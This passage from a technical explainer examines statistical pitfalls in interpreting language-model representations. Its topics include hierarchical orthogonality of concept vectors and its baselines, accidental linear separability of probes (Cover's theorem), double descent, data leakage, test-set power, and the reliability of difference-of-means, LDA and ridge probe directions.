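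The exceptions are more informative. For example, the English-to-French direction overlapped with the French-to-German direction but not with the German-to-Spanish one. This could reflect a shared representation of French, but random vectors would give cosines of −0.5 and 0 in these two cases if the lists contained the same French words. The comparison therefore needs a control with shuffled vectors.

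### Animals and mammals

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent such a concept by a vector ℓ with a definite length. Ideally, every animal word has the same positive dot product with ℓ, and every other word has a dot product of zero. Adding ℓ to h(x) then makes animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. They prove that if such vectors exist,

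ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

They call this hierarchical orthogonality. They also prove that the vectors for a set of categories form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent) if the model can set the categories' probabilities freely.

To test the theory, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each concept's word list included the words of every concept below it, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept concepts with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a Google model of width 2,048, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

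They whitened all 256,000 unembeddings and computed the mean m and covariance S of each concept's whitened vectors. The estimate is a form of LDA:

ℓ = (w·m)w, where w is S⁻¹m scaled to length 1.

S was estimated with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage because a concept could have as few as 50 words for 2,048 coordinates. For randomly chosen words, the true covariance is the identity, so shrinkage should be almost complete and ℓ should be close to the mean m.

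In Gemma-2B, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between child and parent was close to zero throughout the hierarchy. The results for Llama-3-8B were largely the same.

### Nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on categories that should not have this geometry. One set contained emotions, including opposites such as joy and sadness. Another contained five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". They also replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random ones. The plots resembled the originals in every case, and the paper concludes that the published results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

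However, a reader who commented on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* pointed out that the plotted words had also defined the axes, in both the original plots and the new ones. If a category consists of N random tokens in a space of width d, its own tokens average √(d/N) along its mean direction, while other tokens average zero with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 tokens at a width of 2,048, the category would sit about 4.5 standard deviations away from everything else. The nonsense plots were therefore almost certain to look as they did, so they show that this kind of plot is uninformative but don't show that the theory is wrong.

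Another problem with the emotion example is that the plot placed words for joy on axes computed from sadness and from all emotions, without estimating a vector for joy. In a public reply, the original team estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between them, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. The cosine between "sadness" and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, so hierarchical orthogonality does not hold between arbitrary concepts.

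### Nested lists produce right angles

Hierarchical orthogonality does hold for arbitrary nested lists if all token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose that a parent category has P words and its child has K of them. Only a word's dot product with itself contributes, so

m_child · m_parent = K/(KP) = 1/P, and m_parent · m_parent = P/P² = 1/P.

Subtracting one from the other gives (m_child − m_parent) · m_parent = 0. In an example by Golechha and colleagues, the tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and only a is also a "lant". The mean for bleggs is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the mean for lants is (1, 0, 0). Their difference, (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), is perpendicular to the mean for bleggs, even though both categories are meaningless.

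Whitening can make all token vectors exactly perpendicular only if the model is at least as wide as its vocabulary is large. Gemma-2B's vocabulary is 125 times larger than its width, so only an approximate version of the argument applies. If all n whitened vectors have the same length, the average squared cosine between different tokens is

(n − d) / (d(n − 1)),

regardless of what the model has learned. This is zero when n = d. For Gemma-2B it corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.022, the same as for random vectors. A random child category would therefore satisfy hierarchical orthogonality to within about ±0.02. But the formula gives an average over all pairs of tokens, so related words can still have much larger cosines.

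The simplex result is even less specific. Four category vectors form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane, which random vectors in 2,048 dimensions never do. A fifth random vector won't fall inside the tetrahedron either, because a three-dimensional shape has zero volume in the full space. Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi that a random point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of other random points only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, a number with more than 300 digits at d = 2,048.

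### What the controls show

The original team agreed that their first experiments had too few baselines, and the version published at ICLR 2025 contains several. The main one shuffles the unembeddings among the tokens, which keeps the word lists nested but removes their meaning. The table compares the results for Gemma-2B with those from shuffled or random vectors.

| Observation | Shuffled or random vectors | Exceeds the baseline? |
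|---|---|---|
| Unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular | Cosine of about ±0.02 | No |
| Categories form simplices | Always | No |
| Parent is perpendicular to child minus parent, all words | Cosine near 0 | No |
| The same, with separate samples of 70% of the words | Cosine of about −0.2 | Yes |
| Left-out words project onto their concept at about 1, as predicted | About 0 | Yes |
| Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors | Cosine near 0 | Yes |

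The strongest evidence comes from tests on held-out words. Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. Most noun concepts passed, which means that their words share a direction that is not an accident of which words were used to estimate it.

The sampling control for hierarchical orthogonality is harder to interpret. Park and colleagues sampled 70% of each concept's words separately, so some of the child's words were missing from the parent's sample. The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. The −0.2 follows from the overlap between the samples, though Park and colleagues call it highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space. With random vectors, the parent mean's squared length is 1/0.7, or 1.43, times its dot product with the child's mean. For a child with 40% of its parent's words,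 this gives a cosine of −0.21.

The real vectors avoid this drop because the words in a real category share a large common component, so sampling noise contributes little to the length of the mean. This distinguishes them from random vectors, but it doesn't show that the child category is meaningful. If the parent were still the real animals and the child were a random 40% of them, the child would contain the same common component and should also give a cosine near zero.

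Averaging also forces part of the result. If each of a parent's words belongs to exactly one child, the differences between the child and parent means, m_child − m_parent, sum to zero when weighted by the number of words in each child. Their weighted average dot product with the parent's mean is therefore zero, whatever the vectors are. Only the spread around zero is informative, because it shows whether some children are much more typical of the parent than others.

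Another baseline replaces the parent with a randomly chosen concept r and measures the cosine between c − r and r, where c is the child. These cosines are far from zero, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that high dimension does not explain the orthogonality. But if c and r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the contrast between random and real parents arises largely because r has non-zero length.

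Park and colleagues also tested how adding a parent direction of length 1 to h(x) changes the model's output. Moving from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. This test is less independent than it seems, because the change is the dot product of the added direction and the difference between two unembeddings, whatever the text, and the same words had helped to define the direction. With 100 random words in each parent category, we would expect a change of about 6.4 in the parent log-odds, and a change of zero in the child log-odds, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

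Two other examples had parent effects of 9.8 and 14.4. With at least 50 words per category, random words would give at most about 9.1, so these effects seem to exceed the baseline, but the near-zero effect on the children does not.

Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma-2B were no longer close to zero. The result therefore depends on whitening, but this comparison can't show whether whitening reveals the geometry or creates it.

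### Beyond the unembeddings

The theory covers only the final layer, and attempts to find the same geometry in activations have given conflicting results. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that child minus parent (c − p) is perpendicular to the parent (p) at every layer, and that child and parent have an average cosine of 0.72. These findings are closely linked, because if c − p is perpendicular to p, the cosine between c and p must equal the length of p divided by the length of c. Nested random lists would give both results if the child had about half of its parent's words, so how the lists were built matters a great deal.

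*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found no hierarchical orthogonality in how two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, represented mathematical concepts. It applied the LDA method to whitened activations for 120 pairs of concepts and their ancestors. The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones, whereas hierarchical orthogonality would make it zero. If the parent and child vectors are equally long and have a cosine of ρ with each other, the cosine between the parent and the difference is −√((1 − ρ)/2), so true parents and children had a cosine of only about 0.1. The LDA method therefore does not produce hierarchical orthogonality automatically.

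Whitening may still be useful in practice. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on unembeddings and found meaningful features only with whitening. But whitening could help by preventing a few high-variance directions from dominating training, whether or not the resulting angles have any meaning.

### Concepts across languages

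Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the particular directions that whitening rescales matter. They tried to predict concept directions in one language from the corresponding directions in another, using directions taken from activations. They whitened each language's vectors with the covariance of its own unembeddings, rotated one language's vectors to match the other's, and reversed the whitening. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with covariance matrices that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors.

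Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time and random whitening beat it 51.0% (p = 0.95 for the difference). The real eigenvectors therefore gave no advantage. Acharya and colleagues suggest that any benefit comes from damping the high-variance directions, but both rates were about 50%, so there was hardly any benefit to explain. They also added 0.1 to every eigenvalue. If most eigenvalues were much smaller than that, neither version would have whitened the data much, and the test would provide little evidence about the causal inner product.

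*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product to study directions between languages, and examines whether languages from the same family lie in a shared low-dimensional subspace. This test needs a baseline, because any three points lie in a plane. The points for related languages would have to fit a small subspace better than the same number of points for unrelated languages.

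### A simpler source of hierarchy

The similarity between sibling concepts exceeds the shuffled baseline, but it may not take a language model to produce it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. It assumes that this tendency depends only on the distance between two words in the hierarchy and weakens as that distance grows.

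For a symmetrical tree, they proved that the main principal components separate the broad branches first, then progressively finer ones. In a small hierarchy of organisms, one component separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. These components are the counterpart of the waves that appear when similarity depends only on distance along a line.

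Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word embeddings computed directly from co-occurrence counts and in Gemma-2B's unembeddings. They argue that the approximate orthogonality has the same origin. If they are right, the hierarchy in Gemma is real but is not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for representing categories.

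## When does a linear probe separate two classes by accident?

A linear probe can almost always separate its training examples perfectly if there are no more examples than coordinates, even if the labels are random. With 4,096 coordinates, random labels usually remain separable up to about 8,000 examples. Perfect training accuracy on fewer examples is therefore no evidence that a layer encodes a property. Accuracy on new examples is much better evidence, though it can be too high or too low.

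### Counting the labellings

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a linear rule can reproduce. Consider first a rule without an intercept, whose boundary passes through the origin, and let C(n, N) be the number of separable labellings of n points in N dimensions. The proof, as Orhan (2014) sets it out in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds one point at a time. If a boundary that produces a given labelling can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts that point on either side, so the old labelling leads to two new ones. Otherwise it leads to only one. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one dimension, so C(n, N − 1) of the old labellings lead to two new ones, and

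C(n + 1, N) = C(n, N) + C(n, N − 1).

An intercept acts like an extra coordinate that equals 1 for every example, so N = d + 1. Solving the recursion and dividing by the 2ⁿ possible labellings gives the share that a probe can separate:

share = Σ (n − 1 choose i) / 2^(n−1), summed over i from 0 to d.

This is also the probability that n − 1 fair coin flips give at most d heads. It is 1 for d + 1 points, which correspond to only d flips, and exactly one half for 2(d + 1) points, which correspond to 2d + 1 flips.

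In two dimensions, a straight line can separate all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. If the four points are the corners of a square, the line fails only when one pair of opposite corners has one label and the other pair has the other label. In d = 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can separate every labelling of 4,097 points and half of all labellings of 8,194. The separable share falls sharply from 98.5% of labellings at 8,000 points to 1.2% at 8,400.

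The theorem assumes only that the points are in general position, which means no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to d + 1 points. Unequal variances don't matter, because rescaling a direction never changes whether two classes are separable. A low effective rank therefore doesn't make accidental separation less likely unless some directions have exactly zero variance. The classes can't be separated if identical activations have different labels, which can happen in the first layer if every prompt ends with the same token.

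Real training sets are usually separable. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six datasets at each of 28 layers, and a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. Some runs did not converge, so the number of separable cases could be higher.

### When logistic regression has no solution

If a linear rule separates the classes, doubling its weights makes every predicted probability more extreme and lowers the logistic loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the weights grow until the software stops. A penalty on large weights makes the solution finite, but the solution then depends on the size of the penalty.

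Cover's result covers labels that have nothing to do with the activations. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended it to labels that depend on them. They assumed normal activations and labels from a logistic model, and proved that the classes become separable once the aspect ratio γ = d/n exceeds a sharp threshold. For balanced classes the threshold is

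γ* = minₜ E[max(tV − Z, 0)²], with V = YX.

Here X and Z are independent standard normal variables, and Y is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−sX)) and −1 otherwise, so s is the signal strength. If s = 0, the expectation is (1 + t²)/2, and its minimum is one half, which is Cover's threshold.

| Labels | Threshold γ* | Separable below about this many samples, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, half in each class | 0.5 | 8,200 |
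| Random, 90% in one class | 0.255 | 16,100 |
| Balanced, s = 2 (best possible accuracy 78%) | 0.345 | 11,900 |

Unbalanced classes are easier to separate by accident, so a study of a rare property needs about twice as many examples before perfect training accuracy is informative. A real signal also makes separation easier. With 10,000 independent, balanced examples, perfect separation would be strong evidence that the labels and activations are related, but it wouldn't show that the relationship is strong. In the last row of the table, even the best possible probe gets 22% of the labels wrong.

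In simulations with 4,000 samples and 90% of labels in one class, Candès and Sur found that the solution always existed below γ = 0.24 and never above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to elliptical distributions, in which the lengths of the activations can vary more than in a normal distribution.

### More data can make a probe worse

A least-squares probe fits the labels −1 and 1 by linear regression. *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (Kini and Thrampoulidis, 2020) derives a formula for the probe's accuracy on new data when it is fitted without a penalty. The table applies this formula to the signal with s = 2 at d = 4,096, where the coordinates are independent and have variance 1. It also includes the difference of means for comparison.

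| Training examples | Least squares | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56.6% | 57.0% |
| 2,048 | 58.2% | 59.7% |
| 4,000 | 52.8% | 62.8% |
| 8,192 | 65.2% | 66.5% |
| 20,000 | 71.9% | 70.9% |
| 40,960 | 74.7% | 73.7% |

Nearly doubling the data from 2,048 to 4,000 examples reduces the least-squares probe's accuracy almost to chance. As with whitening, the errors peak near n = d because the smallest sample eigenvalues are close to zero. The probe fits noise in the labels by putting very large weights on the directions with these eigenvalues. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) identifies fitting this noise as the sole cause of the peak. *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (2020) derives a lower bound on the error that does not require independent features, so the peak is not limited to simple simulated data.

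The peak's location depends on the method. For unpenalized logistic regression, Kini and Thrampoulidis place it at the separability threshold, where n is more than twice d, though the error changes less with model size than for least squares. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) finds the same pattern for the maximum-margin classifier.

A well-chosen penalty largely solves the problem. In this example, ridge regression gives the least-squares column when the penalty is near zero and the difference of means when it is very large, so the best penalty does at least as well as either. *What causes the test error?* (2020) cites a proof that optimal tuning can remove the peak in linear regression. On real activations from six language models, Gao and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the penalty for each layer, which raised accuracy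 by 3.5 percentage points on average over a fixed penalty.

### Two clouds made of noise

Suppose a researcher has 200 activations of pure noise with width 4,096 and variance 1 in every direction, and randomly labels half of them "true" and half "false". The researcher subtracts one class average from the other and plots the activations along the resulting direction. The two classes form separate clusters whose centers are about nine standard deviations apart. New activations from the same source, also labeled at random, overlap completely along this direction.

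The expected squared distance between the two averages is 4,096 × (1/100 + 1/100), or about 82, so the averages are about 9.05 apart. Within each class, the activations have a standard deviation of about 1 along the line joining the averages.

The gap arises because each activation contributes to its own class average, so it appears even when the activations in a class don't resemble each other. The dot product of an activation with itself is about 4,096, so it contributes about 41 to its dot product with its class's average of 100 activations. Dividing 41 by 9.05, the distance between the two averages, gives 4.5, the distance from the center of each cloud to the midpoint.

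For noise with unequal variances and two classes of equal size, the apparent gap in standard deviations is approximately

2√(PR/n),

where PR is the participation ratio, which usually falls with the effective rank. With a participation ratio of 100, the 200 activations would appear only 1.4 standard deviations apart. If the eigenvalues followed a power law with exponent 1, the participation ratio would be about 48 and the gap about 1. A gap of nine standard deviations in real activations is therefore harder to dismiss than in this simulation, but the researcher has to know the participation ratio to judge it. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation can raise the ratio, and the gap that noise produces with it.

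A low participation ratio does not prevent accidental separation by methods that undo the differences in variance. With at most d + 1 activations in general position, unpenalized least squares maps every training example of a class to the same point. The plot then shows two points with no spread, however unequal the variances are.

### What held-out data fixes

If a test example wasn't used to compute the probe's direction, its score doesn't include its dot product with itself. If the example is also independent of the training examples, the expected accuracy on random labels is 50%, however well the probe fits its training data. This holds only if no earlier step used the test labels.

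Using the labels to select coordinates or components before the split breaks this rule. Suppose a researcher uses all 200 labels to choose the 20 of 4,096 coordinates with the largest class differences. Cross-validating a difference-of-means probe on those 20 would give about 80% accuracy on pure noise. Choosing the 20 of 199 principal components that best separate the classes would give about 70%. The selection has already used the test labels, so the researcher has to repeat it inside each training fold.

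Choosing the layer by its test score has a similar effect. With 100 test examples, the accuracy of a useless probe has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The best of 32 independent layers would score about 60% on average (less if the layers' errors are correlated, as they usually are). *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that results also depend on regularisation, early stopping and how unequal classes are handled. Each gives a researcher more options to try. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by using about 64% of the examples for training, 16% for choosing the penalty and the layer, and 20% for the final test. They also standardised the coordinates with means and standard deviations from the training examples alone.

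A probe can score well on noise if the test set contains near-duplicates of the training prompts. Suppose 100 training activations are noise with random labels, and each test activation comes from a paraphrase of a training prompt, has the same label, and has a correlation of only 0.3 with the original prompt's activation. At a width of 4,096, a difference-of-means probe would classify about 97% of the paraphrases correctly. All versions of a prompt therefore have to be on the same side of the train/test split, as do tokens from the same document.

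Near-duplicates can also lower a score. Gao and colleagues repeated their test on CounterFact, a set of true and false factual statements, keeping all statements about the same subject on the same side of each train-test split. Compared with random splits, average best-layer accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.8% for their probe and from 82.3% to 85.8% for xRFM, a more complex competitor, eliminating their probe's 1.9-point lead. Random splits may have lowered accuracy because the same subject appears in both true and false statements, so a probe that has partly memorised a true statement about the Eiffel Tower would tend to misclassify a false one.

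A confound that is present in every part of the data can go undetected even with a clean split. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. Cross-validated accuracy reached 100% at layer 32, and random relabelling almost never did as well (p < 0.0002). But the three kinds of problem had different formats, which entirely explained the separation. More examples from the same three sources would not have revealed the mistake.

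### Signals that a probe misses

A probe trained on too little data can also miss a real difference between classes. Suppose two equally common classes differ by two standard deviations along one direction, so the best possible probe is right 84% of the time. The table shows what a difference-of-means probe would find at d = 4,096 if the noise has variance 1 in every direction.

| Training examples | Gap in training data, no real difference | Gap in training data, real difference | Accuracy on new data, real difference |
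|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 67% |
| 4,096 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 20,000 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 82% |

With 200 examples, a plot of the training data would look almost the same whether or not the difference is real. Testing the probe on new data can distinguish the two cases, but the probe is so inaccurate that, when the difference is real, 100 test examples would give a significant result (at the 5% level, one-sided) only about half the time. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the layer does not encode the property.

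*Before the Choice* shows how a control task can prevent this mistake. It gave a language model small invented decision problems and tested whether a probe could find, in the model's activations, the continuation of a path the model did not choose. The probe's accuracy was 0.479, which is at chance (0.5). In the control task, the same type of probe had to pick the first state on the chosen path from twelve candidates. It scored 0.399, well below the 0.80 that the study had required in advance, so the study treated the first result as inconclusive.

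Both the layer and the amount of data contributed to the problem. The control score was 0.752 at layer 40, compared with 0.399 at the layer used originally. It also nearly doubled when the training set grew about fourfold. With still more data, the probe at layer 40 reached 0.886 on new worlds. That layer was chosen by its control score on a separate set of worlds.

The unchosen continuation still scored 0.521, with a 95% interval from 0.480 to 0.557. This second negative result is much more informative because the probe could now decode comparable information from the same activations. A large effect is therefore unlikely for this type of probe, though a small one remains plausible. If the true advantage over guessing were 0.02, a further test with about 600 groups of related worlds would have had a 35% chance of detecting it, so the study did not include one.

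A learning curve is a useful check when no control task is available. Gao and colleagues varied the number of training examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and compared their probe's accuracy with a prediction based on the ratio of examples to coordinates. The median correlation was 0.90. If accuracy is still rising when the probe is trained on all the available examples, a low score is weak evidence of what the layer contains.

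### How many test examples are enough?

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real effect, and researchers often aim for 0.8. At that power and the usual two-sided 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 190 test examples to distinguish a probe from guessing if the probe's true accuracy is 60%, 780 if it is 55%, and 4,900 if it is 52%. These numbers apply to a probe that is already trained. Adding test examples makes the estimate of its accuracy more precise but doesn't make the probe more accurate.

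Comparing two probes often takes more data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, used McNemar's test, which counts only the examples where exactly one probe is right. If n₁₀ is the number that only the first gets right and n₀₁ the number that only the second does, the statistic is

χ² = (n₁₀ − n₀₁)² / (n₁₀ + n₀₁).

If two probes differ in accuracy by 3 percentage points and exactly one of them is right on 20% of examples, detecting the difference with a power of 0.8 takes about 1,700 test examples. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 16,000.

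Zhu and colleagues estimated statistical power by repeatedly drawing test sets from their data. They found that 1,024 test examples were too few to tell whether BERT or GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, better encoded the tense of a sentence, but 4,096 were enough. Detecting the damage from briefly training BERT on scrambled text required only 256 examples. A logistic probe and a small neural network differed so little at detecting swapped words that even 16,400 test examples were not enough to tell them apart. Zhu and colleagues recommend treating such a pair as equivalent instead of collecting more data.

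They also propose using a pilot study to calculate how many training examples are needed, based on a bound on how far a trained probe can fall short of the best one. They calculate that an error of at most 0.05 at a width of 4,096 requires about 40,000 independent examples, but they miscount the possible probes. Each of the probe's 4,097 parameters can take 2³² values, so there are (2³²)^4097 possible probes, but they multiply 2³² by 4,097. With the correct count, the bound requires about 73 million examples, which is too pessimistic to be useful.

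Even with the mistake, the bound was far higher than the amount of data the comparisons required. For BERT and GloVe, it ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million training examples, depending on the pilot sample, although about 16,000 were enough in practice. The power estimates don't depend on the bound, so they are still a sound way to plan the size of a test set.

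## How far can the direction found by a probe be trusted?

A linear probe can classify new activations fairly well even if its weights point far from the direction in which the classes differ. This mismatch is harmless if a researcher only wants to predict labels, but it matters if the researcher adds the direction to activations to steer the model, compares it with other directions, or treats it as the model's representation of a concept.

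### The error in a difference of means

Let δ be the true difference between two class means, and suppose that every coordinate has variance σ² within each class. With n/2 examples per class, the error in the difference between the sample means has an expected squared length of σ²d(2/n + 2/n) = 4σ²d/n. In high dimensions this error is almost perpendicular to δ, so the squared length of the estimate is close to the sum of the two squared lengths, and

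cos² ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 4σ²d/n),

where cos is the cosine between the estimated and true directions. If the coordinates are correlated or have unequal variances, the trace of the within-class covariance C replaces σ²d.

For normal data with equal variances, the true direction classifies a share Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) of new examples correctly, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The estimated direction classifies only a share Φ(cos · ‖δ‖/2σ) correctly, a special case of a theorem in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008). The table uses the earlier example with d = 4,096 and class means two standard deviations apart, where cos² is 1/(1 + γ).

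| Training examples | Cosine with the true direction | Angle | Accuracy on new data | Cosine between two independent probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.22 | 78° | 59% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 64° | 67% | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 0.71 | 45° | 76% | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.91 | 24° | 82% | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0° | 84% | 1 |

With 4,096 examples, the probe is only 8 percentage points less accurate than the best possible probe, but its direction is off by 45 degrees. The last column is the square of the second because the errors of two independent probes are almost perpendicular to each other and to δ.

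Researchers can check a direction without knowing the true one. They split the data in half, compute a difference of means in each half, and measure the cosine r between the two. The direction computed from all the data then has a cosine of about √(2r/(1 + r)) with the true one. For example, r = 0.2 gives 0.58. If the halves share documents or templates, r will be too high.

### When does inverting the covariance help?

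The difference of means and the independence rule both ignore correlations between coordinates. The independence rule divides each coordinate's mean difference by that coordinate's variance, which is the same as using the difference of means on standardised data. LDA accounts for the correlations. With unlimited normally distributed data, it is at least as good as any other linear probe, and *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) notes that the independence rule matches it only if the mean difference δ is an eigenvector of the covariance.

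In the toy example of true and false statements, δ is (4, 0) and the covariance has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). If both classes were normal with this covariance, the difference of means would classify 81% of new examples correctly and LDA 93%. The difference of means separates the classes by 0.6 times as many standard deviations as LDA does.

*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) gives a general limit on this loss. If K is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the smallest, the independence rule always achieves at least 2√K/(1 + K) times LDA's separation. The toy example has K = 9 and achieves exactly the bound of 0.6, so it is the worst possible case for that K. At K = 100 the bound is only about 0.2.

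LDA has to estimate the covariance, however, and this adds noise. For normal data with n above d, its accuracy is approximately

Φ(Δ²√(1 − γ) / (2√(Δ² + 4γ))), with Δ² = δᵀC⁻¹δ.

The 4γ term comes from errors in the estimated means. The factor √(1 − γ) comes from errors in the estimated inverse covariance, and it falls to zero as n approaches d.

The next table compares two cases at d = 4,096. In the first, every direction has variance 1 and the class means differ by 2 along one of them. In the second, another direction represents a nuisance, such as answer length. It has variance 100, and the class means also differ by 2 along it. The last column uses (S + 3I)⁻¹ instead of S⁻¹, where S is the sample within-class covariance.

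| Training examples | Difference of means, no nuisance | Difference of means, nuisance | LDA, either case | LDA with a ridge of 3, nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 76% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| 8,192 | 79% | 58% | 72% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 82% | 58% | 79% | 81% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 58% | 83% | 83% |

If there is no nuisance direction, inverting the covariance, as LDA does, only adds noise. When there is one, the difference of means gives it as much weight as the useful direction, and more data doesn't help. Adding a ridge to the covariance before inverting it suppresses the nuisance without amplifying much noise, because the ridge is large compared with the ordinary variances but small compared with the nuisance variance.

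Bickel and Levina proved that when n is below d, the worst-case accuracy of LDA with a pseudo-inverse falls to chance as d/n grows. Their proof uses only noise with the same variance in every direction. The sample eigenvectors then point in random directions, so the pseudo-inverse keeps about n/d of the squared length of the estimated mean difference, or 5% with 200 examples at a width of 4,096. The independence rule avoids this failure as long as K stays bounded. But if every pair of coordinates has the same positive correlation, K grows with d, and the rule's worst-case accuracy also falls to chance.

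*Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013) points out that the argument for this theorem depends on the pseudo-inverse and does not apply to covariance estimates with only positive eigenvalues, such as those with a ridge or shrinkage. The theorem is therefore not a reason to ignore correlations altogether, though it is sometimes cited as one. Bickel and Levina also assumed that the class means can be estimated accurately. Fan and Fan dropped this assumption and showed that errors in the estimated means alone can make the independence rule no better than guessing, even if the true means would allow perfect classification.

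Fan and Fan's remedy is to keep only the coordinates with the clearest class differences. This can preserve accuracy without identifying a fixed set of important coordinates. In the hallucination data of Lee and colleagues, a probe on 200 selected coordinates kept about 98% of the full AUROC. But only 4 of the top 20 coordinates were the same in all five training folds, even though any two of those folds shared three-quarters of their examples.

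### From LDA to the difference of means

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the whole range of probes between the two methods:

w ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀).

The probe's direction approaches the difference of means as λ grows. If S is invertible, it approaches the LDA direction as λ shrinks to zero. With fewer examples than coordinates, S is not invertible, and a λ close to zero instead gives the part of the mean difference that is orthogonal to all the within-class variation. The probe then uses only directions in which the training data show no within-class variation.

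They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with fewer training examples than coordinates. For all six pairs of concept and model, the best probe had λ near the average within-class variance, which corresponds to a shrinkage of about one half. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. So correlations can be well worth estimating even when n is below d.

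Logistic regression covers a similar range as the penalty on its weights varies. With balanced classes and a very strong penalty, it gives the difference of means. With a weak penalty and plenty of normally distributed data, it gives the LDA direction. If the training classes are linearly separable, weakening the penalty leads to the maximum-margin classifier instead. Lee and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.834 for the difference of means, 0.920 for LDA with shrinkage, and 0.952 for logistic regression with a well-chosen penalty.

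No method is best for every model. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) classified texts from their embeddings (vectors that summarise a whole text) using 2 to 10 labelled examples per class. The table shows accuracy on bank customers' questions, with 77 classes and five examples of each. A nearest-centroid classifier extends the difference of means to many classes by assigning each text to the class with the closest mean.

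| Method | BGE-large, width 1,024 | E5-Mistral, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 84.6% | 60.2% |
| Logistic regression, tuned penalty | 85.4% | 72.0% |
| LDA with shrinkage | 82.1% | 76.0% |

Shrinkage LDA beat both alternatives on E5-Mistral in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four sample sizes, but lost to nearest centroid in all 16 on BGE-large. Embedding width does not explain the difference, because LDA kept its lead after Qu reduced the E5-Mistral embeddings to 1,024 dimensions. A plausible reason is that high-variance directions unrelated to the classes distort distances in E5-Mistral, but Qu did not measure this.

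Qu had only five examples per class, but the classes share one covariance matrix, so it could be estimated from all 385 examples pooled together. These give 308 independent deviations from the class means. A study with two classes and five examples of each would have only eight such deviations.

Qu also found that the accuracy of some related methods depended on rounding errors, a warning sign of a badly posed problem. This happened because the methods used a truncated pseudo-inverse, and the truncation removed all the information about differences between classes. Changing only the number of processor threads shifted their accuracy by up to 57 percentage points. Adding a ridge made the results reproducible.

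### Weights are not patterns

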